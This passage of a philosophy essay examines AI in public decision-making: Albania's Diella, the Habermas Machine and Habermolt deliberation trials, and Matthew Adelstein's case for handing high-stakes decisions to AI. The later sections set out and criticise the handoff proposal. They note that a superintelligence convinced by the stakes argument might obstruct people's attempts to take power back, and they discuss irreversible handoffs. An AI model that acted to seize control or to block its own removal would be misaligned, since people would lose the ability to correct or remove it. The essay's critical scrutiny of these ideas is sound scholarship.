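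6. Relying on them therefore threatens legitimacy in one way while improving it in another.

The argument relies on Danaher's view that legitimacy depends on both procedure and results. He thinks results can't be all that matters, because a trial might then be legitimate even if investigators got accurate evidence by treating witnesses cruelly. But a procedure that treats everyone with respect is no good either if it reliably leads to disaster. Someone who cares only about results could stop at step 3 and hand over the decisions.

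Keeping people involved does not easily solve the problem. Danaher distinguishes systems that act only on a human command, systems that act by themselves unless a person overrides them, and systems with no human oversight. A tax authority could use software that picks people to audit when an inspector asks for names, or software that issues court summonses unless she stops it. In either case, if she can't understand why it picked a particular taxpayer, she is in a poor position to disagree. Danaher is fairly pessimistic because he thinks that resisting such systems would mean giving up benefits people have good reason to want, and that it is hard to restore understanding and participation while keeping the systems.

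Critics can reply that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads officials to breach duties they owe the public, and that it is not wrong in itself. Nobody understands how an airport drug dog's nose works, and the dog can't explain itself, but this hardly matters because an officer opens and checks any suitcase the dog sits down next to. Human judgment is also opaque. An official who scores a bid 22 out of 30 may not really know why she didn't give it 24.

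On this view, whether Diella is acceptable in a given role depends on what the officials owe to the people affected. If Diella only flagged suspicious bids for an investigator to check, its opacity would be no worse than the dog's. But if it rejected a bid and the company had a right to know why, the government would be failing in a duty, because nobody could give a true answer.

This improves on a general objection to opacity, and a government can see from it what to fix. It works less well against the part of Danaher's argument about participation. Even if no single decision breached a duty to anyone, software that shaped most public decisions in ways few people could follow might leave citizens knowing too little to argue about them or vote on them sensibly. Thompson would say that they had lost competent control. One could answer that the government also has a duty to keep its citizens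 able to judge what it does, but the critics' position would then be close to Danaher's.

### Tests from administrative law

Legislatures have long let unelected people make binding decisions, and administrative law exists largely to keep those people accountable. British and American courts have developed tests for when such delegation is acceptable. These tests do not bind Albanian courts, but they are more precise than anything the Albanian government has published about Diella.

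The legislature has to make the basic choices itself. In 1928 the US Supreme Court let Congress give the president power to adjust tariffs because Congress had set an "intelligible principle" for him to follow. A law requiring officials to accept the cheapest bid that meets certain published requirements would easily pass this test, whether a person or a program compared the bids. An instruction to Diella to buy whatever was best for Albania should fail it, because Diella would then have to decide how much extra a road may cost if it creates local jobs or spares a forest, which is a political question in a democracy.

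Responsibility also has to stay with someone who can be made to answer. In the *Carltona* case of 1943, an English court allowed a civil servant to requisition a factory in a minister's name. It reasoned that ministers cannot do everything in person, and that the minister must answer to Parliament for what the civil servant does. The Albanian decrees similarly make Rama answer for Diella. But a British minister can ask the civil servant to explain her decision and move her to another job if the explanation is bad. Rama's responsibility will mean much less if nobody at AKSHI can tell him why Diella rated one bid above another.

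An official who has discretion must use it. She may take advice, from software or from anyone else, but courts can quash her decision if she treated the advice as an order. Because this test looks at how she decided as well as who had the legal power, it covers the tired official who signs every ranking, whom the Constitutional Court's approach would miss. The test is hard to enforce because nobody can see whether she thought about a ranking before she signed it. Records would help, since an official who approves 500 rankings in a month and spends 20 seconds on each is not using her discretion.

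Finally, a government body may have to give reasons that a court can examine. In 1983 the US Supreme Court ruled against the Reagan administration for scrapping a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The agency responsible had concluded that the seat belts might not work, but it never explained why it didn't require airbags instead. The judges could see this gap without being experts on car safety. For Diella to meet this requirement, the audits that the government has promised would have to record the reasons for each score as well as the score itself. A company that lost a contract would need to see those reasons in enough detail for its lawyer to find a similar gap.

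## AI-assisted deliberation and who makes a collective decision

When a tired official signs whatever ranking a program produces, the program is in effect making her decisions. When a program helps a group agree, it is harder to say who has decided. The AI company Google DeepMind built such a program and named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

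### How the Habermas Machine works

A group of about five people spends 15 minutes on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, but the members never speak to each other.

1. Each member privately writes a short opinion, usually with reasons.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts 16 statements that the whole group might accept.
3. A second model predicts, from each member's opinion, how that member would rank the 16 drafts.
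4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were ballots and keeps the winner. It repeats the drafting and predicting to get several winners.
5. The members rank these statements themselves, and each writes a criticism of the one that comes top.
6. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements in the same way. The members rank those too, then choose between the best original and the best revision.

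The system combines rankings by the Schulze method, which compares the drafts two at a time and picks any draft that beats all the others. Compromises tend to do well under this method. Suppose two members want to lower the voting age, two want to keep it, and one wants to lower it for local elections only. If the other four all rank the local-elections draft second, it beats each rival by three votes to two, though only one member ranks it first.

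### What the trials found

Tessler and colleagues first compared the machine with human mediators. In each of 75 groups of six, they picked one member at random to write a group statement. The writers received training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length. The human mediators were amateurs, so the result is only weak evidence of how the machine compares with professionals.

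Criticism improved the statements. Members preferred the revised version to the original about two thirds of the time. Revisions that used the members' criticisms also did better than revisions that ignored them, so members did not prefer the revised version just because it came later.

Members also came to agree more. The researchers scored a group's agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group that split four to one scored 60. Scores rose by about eight points on average, and in one set of trials the share of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 percent. Agreement did not change in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions. Opinion shifted toward the majority side more often than toward the minority. But minority opinions, on average 29 percent of the total, had 29 percent of the weight in the first statements and 36 percent in the revised ones.

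In two thirds of rounds, participants said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written themselves.

The last trial was a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people who matched the British population in age, ethnicity, region and other respects. Every group discussed the same nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent, while views on Brexit did not change. Such shifts could reflect better arguments or bias in the model, but the researchers found no evidence that groups moved toward whichever side the model's statements favored. The assembly heard no experts and the model does not check facts, so a misinformed group could agree on something false. Nothing depended on the outcome either,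 so the trials cannot show whether people would obey a rule more willingly if they had helped write it.

### From mediators to representatives

Language models can now read a thousand opinions at once, but people can't easily check the statements the models write from them. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, warn that a statement for so large a group might include opinions nobody expressed, or be so bland that it has almost no content. They suggest working in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the model would look for common ground at each table, then among ten tables at a time, and then among the ten resulting groups. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage.

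Working in stages can distort the result, though. If a simple majority prevailed at each stage, 216 residents could decide the outcome for all 1,000 by winning six of ten votes at six of ten tables in six of ten clusters. A machine that looks for compromises makes this less likely, but a view that narrowly loses at most tables could still disappear before the end.

Tessler and colleagues raise other problems in the same paper. The model may make worse predictions for people who write in non-standard English, and participants may misstate their views to influence the outcome when the stakes are real. They suggest letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings. They also say that anything the machine writes is a proposal that people remain free to reject.

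According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe raised a more basic objection in 2025, arguing that aiming for the greatest possible agreement may conflict with deliberation itself and that Habermas never said people should deliberate in order to reach consensus. A group that finds out exactly why it disagrees may have deliberated very well. The Habermas Machine can write a statement that explains the disagreement, but it will select that statement only if it predicts the members will like it.

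In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) went further and let AI agents deliberate in people's place. On their public platform, an agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. It can then join discussions by itself, write an opinion for the user, propose statements for the whole group and rank everyone's proposals. Users need not know which discussions their agents have joined, though they receive a weekly request by email to review something the agent has done.

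Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of the platform's own agents, only eight had ever revised one. There are signs that the agents did not represent the other 83 well, though these users may have been satisfied. Opinions that agents wrote by themselves were more alike than opinions that followed an interview on the topic (0.745 against 0.649 on a similarity measure with a maximum of 1). This comparison is tentative because only 33 opinions followed an interview. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes on a user did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues suspect that the opinions reflected the model's own leanings instead of the users' views. Correcting an agent changes what it will write in future but not what it has already contributed to other discussions.

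### What it takes to do something together

On Habermolt, a group can end up with a shared statement although its members have done nothing together. The philosopher Michael Bratman's account of shared intention, which Lovett and Zuehl adapt to politics, explains what is missing. You and your partner share an intention to paint your house blue if three things are true:

- Each of you aims at the two of you painting it blue.
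- Each of you plans to do a part of the work, and the plans fit together. You might do the front and back while your partner does the sides.
- Each of you will do your part only if you expect the other to do theirs.

People who share an intention of this kind are joint authors of what it brings about. Suppose that many Americans voted for Franklin Roosevelt in 1932 because they wanted to create public pensions together and expected enough others to do the same. They would be joint authors of the Social Security Act that followed in 1935.

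Getting what one wants is not enough for collective self-rule. The privates who helped liberate France in 1944 presumably wanted to do so, but Lovett and Zuehl deny that the army was an example of self-rule, because soldiers who preferred a different campaign could not have organized one without facing a court-martial. They also doubt that people author anything if a third party keeps arranging the world to fit their shared aims. It is also not enough that people would have supported a policy if they had known more, because support that nobody gave cannot have caused the policy.

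Neufeld (2019), in *Shared intentions, public reason, and political autonomy*, also builds on Bratman. He holds that citizens achieve full political autonomy as members of a "civic people" who govern themselves by public reasoning. On such a view, it would matter whether a machine mediating between citizens passes on their reasons as well as their positions.

Stilz starts from coercion instead. As Lovett and Zuehl present her recent work, a state threatens people's autonomy by forcing them to obey, but they can still be autonomous if its use of force reflects their own judgments about who should govern them and how. An institution could meet this condition even if the people it governs did not build it together.

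### One vote among millions

Suppose a town votes by 6,000 to 4,000 to ban cars from its center. The ban would still have passed if any one of the 6,000 supporters had not voted, so no individual voter seems to have brought it about.

Lovett and Zuehl reply that something can be a cause without being decisive. Every atom in a brick helps to break a window, though the window would have broken even if any one atom had been missing. A critic might accept this but object that a six-thousandth of the credit for a traffic rule is not worth having. Lovett and Zuehl answer that how far a person is an author depends on what the shared intention achieved, and it can achieve more when more people share it. She must have contributed something, but her authorship does not grow in proportion to her own influence.

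If the whole town voted on whom you marry, you could still be a joint author of your marriage. Lovett and Zuehl say this would be bad because you would often lose the vote, and even when you won, you would not have got your way had you preferred someone else. Both points also apply to a town's ban on cars. Joint authorship therefore looks like a weaker good than control over one's own life, but it may still be worth having in politics, because a town can have only one rule about cars and everyone has to live with it.

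The 4,000 who voted against the ban did not author it. According to Lovett and Zuehl, they may still have authored much of the law they live under, because laws accumulate and people who lose today have often won in the past. Lovett and Zuehl accept that, on their view, people who are always in the minority have little share in self-government.

The Habermas Machine might do more for the outvoted than a yes-or-no ballot does, since its revised statements gave minority opinions extra weight. But a summary doesn't guarantee each person even a small part in the result, as a count does by adding one to the total for every ballot. If a model reads 6,000 opinions and the last 2,000 repeat earlier ones, it might write the same statement without them.

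### Deferring blindly

Citizens of a large democracy have to leave most decisions to others. Lafont (2020), in *Democracy without Shortcuts*, objects only when they must do so blindly. A citizen who has some control over her representatives has reason to think they will decide roughly as she would have with enough time and information. If she defers blindly, she has neither that control nor that reason. She has to obey whatever the others decide without being able to judge whether it is reasonable, so she cannot see the laws as her own.

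Lafont separates this complaint from Pettit's. Domination concerns who has power over whom, while people can be alienated from a law because of what it says, even if nobody has more power than anyone else. Suppose a lottery picked 300 citizens to make the laws. Everyone would have had the same chance of being picked, but the rest would have to obey whatever the 300 decided, including laws they thought seriously unjust. Lafont wants citizens to be able to demand proper reasons for any law they cannot accept, in court if necessary, and to have the law changed if nobody can provide such reasons.

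One reply is that people can sensibly defer to someone whose reasons they can't follow, as long as they judge for themselves whom to trust and when to stop. Lafont does not deny that blind deference can be sensible, but she says that people who defer blindly on a question are no longer governing themselves on it. The dispute is about whether choosing whom to trust gives people enough control.

An accurate predictive model is a difficult case for Lafont. If a model had matched people's considered judgments 95 times out of 100, they would have good reason to expect it to decide as they would, perhaps better reason than they have to expect the same of their members of parliament. She could reply that people can check the model's record only while they keep forming considered judgments of their own. If they left all the thinking to the model, they would soon have no judgments to compare its predictions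 with.

### Approving what one does not understand

In *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, Slater (2025) imagines an AI named Landru, after a computer in *Star Trek*. The AI learns what people want from surveys and social media and designs better policies than politicians do. Politicians start to copy its proposals, and eventually the people vote to let it make policy by itself.

Slater thinks the people would lose something even if every law were the one they would have chosen. If an assistant orders office furniture without asking his employer, she can fairly object, even if she would have ordered the same furniture the next day. If she had told him to make such decisions, he would not have wronged her, but she still would not have made this one herself.

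According to Slater, the people under Landru lack authorization. A group is autonomous only if its decisions are recognizably its own and it can be responsible for the consequences. People cannot be responsible for policies they know nothing about. He concludes that the public must have access to the reasons for a policy and a regular say, so a single vote to install Landru would not be enough. Not every citizen needs to follow the reasons, as long as some can and they explain them to the rest. Nobody can do this if the system is opaque in Danaher's sense.

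Ignorance is also a problem for joint authorship. Adam Lovett (2020), one of the two philosophers who defend it, argues in *Democratic Autonomy and the Shortcomings of Citizens* that people lack democratic autonomy if they don't know what their political choices will lead to, or if others can shape their views too easily. By that standard, the reasons people changed their minds in the Habermas Machine trials matter a great deal.

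If the requirement were demanding, citizens would have authorized very few of their existing laws, since hardly anyone knows what is in their country's last budget. Slater therefore lets the amount of detail vary and rules out only complete ignorance. But a one-page summary might then be enough, and if Landru wrote it, people would be approving Landru's account of its own work.

### Four ways to decide about the cars

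Suppose the town uses AI in deciding whether to ban cars. It could use a model only to summarize what 10,000 residents have written, then debate and vote as usual. If the summary is accurate, the town loses nothing on any of these accounts. Joint authorship may even increase, because residents can adjust to one another, as the players in a jazz quartet do, only if they know what the others think. If the summary falsely reports widespread support for the ban, residents will adjust to views their neighbors don't hold.

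The model might instead write three plans for residents to choose from. The residents still bring about the result, so for Lovett and Zuehl the loss depends on whether residents find the options acceptable and whether the options really differ. Three versions of the same ban would leave them little to author. The Habermas Machine has this weakness because it shows people only drafts that have won its simulated election, and its designers did nothing special to make the drafts varied. A town could reduce the problem by letting any resident add a plan. Slater would be satisfied if residents understood the plans before they voted, and Lafont would also want those who lost to be able to contest the result.

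A further difficulty is that people agree most easily on vague statements, which leave the details undecided. When AI models rated winning statements on Habermolt from 1 for pure principle to 5 for a drafted policy, the average was between 1.5 and 2.2, depending on the model. If residents approve "a calmer town center" and an AI model works out which streets to close, the residents have decided on the goal but not on the street plan.

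The town could also skip the vote and act on the model's prediction of it. The model's mistakes might matter little if they are spread evenly across both sides. If 55 percent of residents favor the ban and the model misreads one in ten on each side, it still predicts 54 percent in favor. But if it reads every opponent correctly and misreads one supporter in five, it predicts 44 percent, and the ban fails.

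Even with perfect predictions, Lovett and Zuehl should say that joint authorship is lost at this point. The residents' opinions actually affect the result, but nobody planned to contribute to a shared decision or relied on others to do so. The residents are like shoppers whose purchases raise the price of coffee without any of them intending it. Slater would also find a loss, because nobody authorized the ban. Lafont's answer would depend on whether residents still judge the question for themselves and can overturn the result. People who send their own agents, as on Habermolt, come closer to taking part, but someone who doesn't know that a discussion took place can hardly have intended to influence its outcome.

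Finally, the model might decide for itself what is best for the town. If the residents could easily remove it, Lovett and Zuehl would treat them like villagers who choose to keep their elders. The residents would have authored the model's rule over them, but not the ban. Stilz's condition about coercion, taken alone, is more permissive. If all the residents judged that a machine should govern them, its orders would reflect their judgment about who should rule. The loss would come later, if they changed their minds or their children disagreed, and the machine stayed in charge. Her view that people have an interest in making shared political projects suggests an earlier loss. Lafont would object as soon as residents had to accept the model's decisions without being able to contest them. Slater would require regular votes on policies that the model had explained, so the town would again be choosing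 among the model's proposals.

A machine can still make individual decisions under a rule that people wrote. In the United States, a formula helps decide who receives a donated kidney. Tessler and colleagues describe how patients, doctors and other members of the public helped redesign it over 20 years, through rounds of consultation, until it weighed ten variables. The people affected therefore had a part in deciding what should count when an algorithm applies the formula to each case.

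The accounts disagree about the town mainly because they disagree about whether people can make a decision their own after somebody else has made it. Lovett and Zuehl think they cannot, because authorship depends on how the decision came about. Lafont cares more about whether people can live under a law without acting against their own judgment, which a good explanation or a successful challenge can make possible even after the law has passed. Slater treats the people as a single agent that can adopt a draft by approving it, much as an employer signs a letter that her assistant wrote. Lovett and Zuehl object that it is unclear what such an agent's autonomy would do for its individual members. A resident who voted against the ban does seem to live in an autonomous town, as Slater's account implies, but that does not give her any part in making the ban.

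## Adelstein's proposal to hand high-stakes decisions to AI

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues for an eventual handoff, a lasting transfer of most high-stakes decisions from people to AI systems. Bentham's Bulldog is the online pen name of Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organization. Adelstein thinks the best future includes a handoff, provided that the right AIs take over, whereas many writers regard a handoff as a catastrophe to prevent.

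### Why hand off at all?

Adelstein's three main reasons are virtue, competence and speed. Evolution gave people only a limited share of each virtue, whereas AI designers can aim at virtue directly. He thinks AI models are already friendlier and more reflective than people. He suspects that if Anthropic's model Claude were coherent enough to be president, he would prefer its decisions to those of most presidents. Competence matters because he expects future problems to be very hard, such as how to divide the resources of space without wasting them in a race to grab them. Speed matters because, when technology is changing very fast, some threats may need a response sooner than any person can give one.

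Adelstein rejects the alternative of people staying in charge and taking advice from AI. He argues that an amateur with a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves would not improve them. He also expects people to ignore the advice that matters most. Almost all sentient creatures are wild animals, and he thinks most people wouldn't care if a superintelligence told them that wild animals' suffering was a very serious problem. People tend to correct the moral errors they don't mind correcting, so the errors that remain are the ones they would most resist giving up.

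The chess comparison assumes that the amateur and Carlsen want the same thing. The amateur would be foolish to overrule Carlsen's choice of move, but his skill at chess gives him no say in whether she stops playing to have dinner. Political disputes are often about what to aim for as well as how to get it.

Adelstein wants AIs that revise their values in response to good moral arguments. He opposes building AIs that preserve today's values, because any past society that had done this would have preserved its cruelties, and he doubts that ours is the first society without any. He thinks the AIs should find and follow objective moral truths if there are any. If there are none, they should act on a compromise, as if moral theories were voting in a parliament, with seats in proportion to the support each would have if people reflected ideally. He guesses that a world run on this compromise would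 have less than a tenth of the value of one run on the true moral theory, and that a world nobody steers would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise world. On these guesses, carrying on as we are could lose more than 99 percent of the future's potential value.

He would hand over most critical decisions only to AIs that met six conditions:

1. There is strong evidence that they are not scheming, either from how they behave when they could misbehave or from research into their inner workings.
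2. They are good at philosophy and want to find out what is right, even if this means disagreeing with people.
3. They are willing to keep changing their values and do not want to lock in the ones they have.
4. Their preferences are otherwise stable, and change only for good reasons.
5. They are intelligent enough for the decisions in question. For most decisions, this means far more intelligent than people.
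6. They have done well at lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and then in a period when people made the big decisions mostly in consultation with them.

The condition about philosophy is the hardest to check. In a follow-up, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Adelstein accepts that answers to philosophical questions generally can't be verified. On Forethought's podcast, he discusses his idea of training AIs with different standards of reasoning to see whether they reach the same conclusions. In the original essay, he suggests letting AIs act only on plans that the leading models of several companies agree on, so that no company could use its own model to seize power. But agreement would be weak evidence of truth if all the models had learned from much the same books and websites.

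Adelstein describes several routes to a handoff. Countries could give political rights to digital minds (conscious beings that run on computers), which could come to outnumber people. Voters could elect AI representatives, an idea discussed on the podcast as "President Claude". AIs could gradually take over decisions because they make them better. Or rival groups could agree to let AIs settle moral questions, each expecting the AIs to take its side. The flaw in this last route is that the groups expect incompatible results. If a rancher and a vegan both signed such a deal, at least one of them would be wrong about whether the AIs would allow cattle farming. People who agreed to a procedure only because they expected one result probably have not authorized the opposite result.

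### Votes for digital minds

Handing the most important decisions to AI would leave most people with no part in them. Adelstein's first answer to this objection is that refusing to do so could exclude far more beings. He expects almost all future beings that can feel pleasure or pain to be digital minds. If such minds deserve the vote, he argues, humans can stay in charge only by denying it to nearly the whole population.

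*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) illustrates the complaint with Emma, an imaginary AI whose mind is much like an ordinary adult's. Emma lives under laws and other rules but cannot vote, own property or sign a contract. Her maker, OpenMind, doesn't let her form political opinions, because they might anger some of its users. If it is bad for people to be ruled without a say, even by good rulers, it is hard to explain why it isn't bad for Emma.

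Yet equal votes could end human self-government quickly. Suppose a country has 50 million human voters and 50 billion digital ones, so that humans cast one vote in 1,001. Even if all the humans voted the same way, they could change the result only when digital voters were split more evenly than 50.05 to 49.95 percent. Humans would still have individual votes but almost no collective control over the laws they lived under.

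Digital minds may also be easy to copy. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) imagines a being that can divide into several individuals and merge again. If every copy gets a vote, a candidate who is 2 million votes short could win with one loyal digital supporter that doubles 21 times before the election. If all the copies share one vote, those that want to stay separate will have hardly any representation unless they merge, which might be like a death sentence for them. Whoever owned the computers could also manufacture voters, so counting every copy might give power to the owners rather than to digital minds.

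*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says there is a case for giving digital people more limited rights, such as rights to own property, make contracts and sue those who harm them. It also warns that some rights could make an AI takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. Mill would have doubted that protection without a vote is enough, since he thought even well-meaning rulers overlook people who cannot speak up for themselves.

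Another option is to require two majorities, one of people and one of digital minds, for any law that binds both. Neither group could then rule the other. Switzerland has a similar rule for amending its constitution, which requires majorities of both voters and cantons. Adelstein overlooks such arrangements when he says that, once digital minds are very numerous, the only way to prevent a handoff is to disenfranchise them. He could fairly answer that separate representation has a bad history. South Africa's 1983 constitution gave white, Coloured and Indian citizens separate chambers of parliament, made the white chamber the largest, and gave the Black majority none. A veto for a group with only one in a thousand voters is also hard to reconcile with political equality, though without it that group might never affect a decision again.

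The argument from digital minds also doesn't support the handoff Adelstein wants. If Emma deserves a vote, it is because she has interests of her own, not because she is wise. Citizenship doesn't require wisdom, so a billion digital citizens might be as selfish and careless as human ones, and they would not necessarily meet any of the six conditions. *personhood for digital minds is good* suggests that they might improve policy, because the typical voter knows little compared with an AI, but it also warns of more lobbying for special favors.

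The number of digital minds will also depend partly on human choices. A generation that created a thousand digital citizens for every human one would be deciding how much its grandchildren could govern themselves. It could avoid the dilemma by waiting to create digital citizens until it knew how to share power with them, although one country's restraint would not stop other countries from creating them.

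### Keeping the solar system

Adelstein also offers a compromise in which people would have full control of the solar system and a generous share of resources, while AIs would decide what to do with the rest of the universe. He thinks few people care much about distant galaxies, which would take a very long time to reach.

Defenders of self-government would get most of what they want under this proposal. People would keep their parliaments, courts and taxes, and would give up territory they had never occupied. They would have no say in some very important decisions, but they would still govern themselves, just as Norwegians do without a vote on what Brazil does with the Amazon.

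However, the compromise conflicts with his answer about digital minds. If billions of them lived on computers in the solar system, human control there would disenfranchise them, which was his objection to human control in general. He also accepts that people might keep making serious moral errors there.

It is also unclear who would enforce it. In the Treaty of Medicine Lodge of 1867, the United States agreed that a cession of land from the Kiowa and Comanche reservation would be valid only if three quarters of the adult men signed it. Congress later opened the reservation to settlers, although the tribes said that too few had signed. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had the power to break the treaty. AIs with the resources of a galaxy might be much more honorable than Congress was, but people would still govern themselves only because the AIs allowed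 it, which is Sparrow's objection to even a friendly superintelligence.

### Elections, children and heirs

Adelstein argues that representative democracy already involves handing off decisions, because voters leave most of them to the people they elect. But voters can take the power back. A member of parliament serves a limited term, has to answer for what she does, and loses her seat if enough voters turn against her. An AI president that served on the same terms would be exercising delegated power, and a republican would have little to object to as long as voters really could dismiss it. If a country elected a wise woman for life and let her choose her successors, it would not remain a democracy just because it had voted for her.

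He also points out that few people object to denying children the vote. But a ten-year-old will have the same vote as everyone else in a few years, whereas people and their children would never catch up with a superintelligence.

Adelstein's comparison with future generations bears most directly on what one generation owes another. Control of society passes from the old to the young without anybody deciding it should. Most old people accept this even though they disagree with the young about a lot, and they would oppose any plan to fix their own values forever. Adelstein thinks we could come to see a transfer to AIs in the same way. But the young govern themselves when they take over from the old, whereas after a handoff the next generation of people would inherit a government run by AIs.

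A defender of Adelstein could reply that digital minds would be our successors too. If they governed themselves together, self-government would continue on a larger scale than ever before. That would be worth a great deal, but it would not satisfy human grandchildren's claim, just as a farmer who leaves his land to a gifted stranger may do what is best for the land but still leaves his daughter without a farm.

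### Does it matter who decides?

Adelstein thinks it plausible that democratic participation is valuable only for its results. He writes that nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer must have a say in which treatments to develop, and that most voters know relatively little about what they vote on.

The philosopher Richard Arneson defends this instrumentalist view in *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy* (2003). He argues that when democracy is legitimate, it is because it has better consequences for people over time than any feasible alternative. A vote is a share of power over other people, so the right to vote needs more justification than the right to run one's own life. A woman may choose her own religion even if she chooses badly, but it is harder to see why she should help choose her neighbors' laws if they would be better off without her involvement.

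In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan compares voters to jurors. If a jury ignored the evidence and convicted a man, he could object even though every juror had an equal vote, and Brennan thinks citizens can object to an ignorant electorate on the same grounds. Brennan would be willing to try epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, for instance by giving extra votes to people who pass a test of basic political knowledge. He recommends this only if it would work better than democracy in practice. By that standard, rule by AI would be preferable to both if it worked better than either.

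Estlund objects that epistocracy rests on the expert/boss fallacy. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he imagines saying to an expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He argues that authority over people needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and that reasonable people will disagree about who the moral experts are. The cancer example supports his objection. Oncologists should decide which drugs to test because they know more, but their decision doesn't bind patients the way a law binds everyone, since a patient can still refuse the drug.

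A superintelligence would make this reply somewhat harder to defend. If it had cured most diseases and foreseen every recession for 50 years, it might be unreasonable to deny that it was an expert on medicine and the economy. But no such record could show that it was right about how much a wild animal's suffering matters or how many happy people there should be, and these are the sorts of questions Adelstein most wants it to settle. He suggests that once people are satisfied that an AI is good at philosophy, they can ask it whether there are moral truths. People who were not satisfied would have no reason to accept its answer, but they would still have to live under its decisions.

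Adelstein adds that if ruling people is wrong, AIs with better moral judgment than ours would realize this and leave people free. People would then govern themselves only if the AIs agreed with Estlund.

Even an elected superintelligence could weaken democratic authority. According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), legitimacy depends on authorization that people give conditionally, within a community of relative equals. If people believed that a ruler's judgment was superintelligent, they would feel unqualified to resist it. Their authorization would become unconditional because they would see no grounds for withdrawing it. Voters might regain the confidence to resist if the ruler made some obvious mistakes, but a ruler that meets Adelstein's conditions would seldom make any.

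Experts who choose an AI's values for everyone else raise a similar problem at an earlier stage. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) consider the complaints that these experts would have illegitimate authority over other people and that people would be illegitimately coerced. They find the coercion complaint more promising, but say it depends on several further claims, including that an AI's values can really coerce its users and that a democratic procedure could justify the coercion. It is doubtful that a chatbot coerces anyone by declining to write a story. AIs that controlled the legal system, as Adelstein proposes, clearly could coerce people, so the complaint is much stronger against a handoff than against today's chatbots.

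### The arithmetic of the stakes

Adelstein thinks the stakes justify a handoff even if people lose something valuable in it. He cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion digital minds for every human, though he warns against taking the number too literally. He concludes that if AIs are more likely than people to care about these minds, a handoff would be expected to benefit at least billions of them for each person it disenfranchised.

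Suppose a handoff raised each digital mind's chance of a good life by only one in a million. A quadrillion divided by a million is a billion, so we could expect a billion more good lives for each person who lost a say. Now suppose self-government is worth as much to each person as 1,000 good lives, which is far more than almost anyone would claim. The expected gain would still be a million times the loss. If self-rule is one value to be weighed against others, no plausible weight for it will change the answer.

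But the quadrillion multiplies risks as well as benefits. Suppose the handoff also lowered each digital mind's chance of a good life by two in a million, because the AIs might turn out worse than they had seemed. The expected result would be a net loss of a billion good lives for each person, on top of the loss of self-rule. With a number this large, everything depends on which of two tiny probabilities is bigger, and nobody can estimate either of them that precisely. Adelstein's six conditions are meant to reduce the risk, but they would have to be extremely reliable to tip the calculation clearly in his favor.

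Large stakes can also be a reason to wait. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that, for a utilitarian, reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth delaying settling space by more than 10 million years. By the same reasoning, another century of human government would be worth accepting for even a slightly better chance of a good handoff. Adelstein could answer that the hardest decisions will come quickly, and he worries that measures to prevent a handoff in the short term could prevent it forever. Those are reasons to be ready early, but they don't show that people should hand over any decision that can wait.

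The calculation fails if self-government is a right that limits what others may do to bring about more good overall. For example, a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient and use her organs to save five others. If later generations have a right to govern themselves, their ancestors may not take it away just because other people would gain more than their descendants would lose.

Adelstein has a good reply to this. He says it would be worth disenfranchising one person to prevent a global war that would wipe out a continent, and most people who believe in rights would agree. They think rights can give way when enough is at stake, and billions of people against one seems like enough.

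The kind of benefit at stake also matters. The people on the continent exist and would be killed, while many of the quadrillion digital minds would be happy beings whom AIs would create and people would not. On some views, failing to create a happy being wrongs nobody, so no one would have a claim that could override the right to self-government. The claim is much stronger for digital minds that would exist and suffer under human rule. A people's right to govern itself does not include a right to torture others. But a constitution that banned cruelty to digital minds could protect them without taking away anyone's vote, and a defender of rights would want to try that before accepting a handoff. Adelstein doubts that people would care enough to pass such laws. If he is right, people would have to choose between governing themselves and protecting others, and many believers in rights might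 then side with him.

His compromise would avoid most of this conflict, because nearly everything at stake lies outside the solar system. But adding up welfare does not support even the compromise. If the quadrillion minds were spread evenly over 100 billion stars, our sun would still have 10,000 of them for each person. AIs that cared only about total welfare might therefore want the solar system too. People could rely on keeping it only if the AIs thought that a promise or a right can sometimes matter more than the total.

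### Could people take the power back?

Adelstein thinks that if a handoff happens early, people should be able to reverse it through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. But he denies that keeping power in human hands is always the cautious choice. People have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods, and he sees no obvious reason to think that starting with human control and perhaps moving to AI is less risky than the reverse.

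People who keep power can still give it to AIs later, but once they hand it to a superintelligence, they may be able to get it back only if the superintelligence agrees. Adelstein's argument from the stakes also makes reversal look dangerous. If human control would waste most of the value in the universe, a process that let people resume control would put that value at risk, and AIs that accepted the argument would have a reason to obstruct that process.

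Forethought's podcast raises the alternative of an irreversible handoff, in which people "tie [themselves] to the mast". In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus chooses to have his crew tie him to the mast so he can hear the Sirens' song without steering toward them, and the crew unties him once the ship has passed. But an irreversible handoff, like a constitution nobody can amend, would bind people who never agreed to it.

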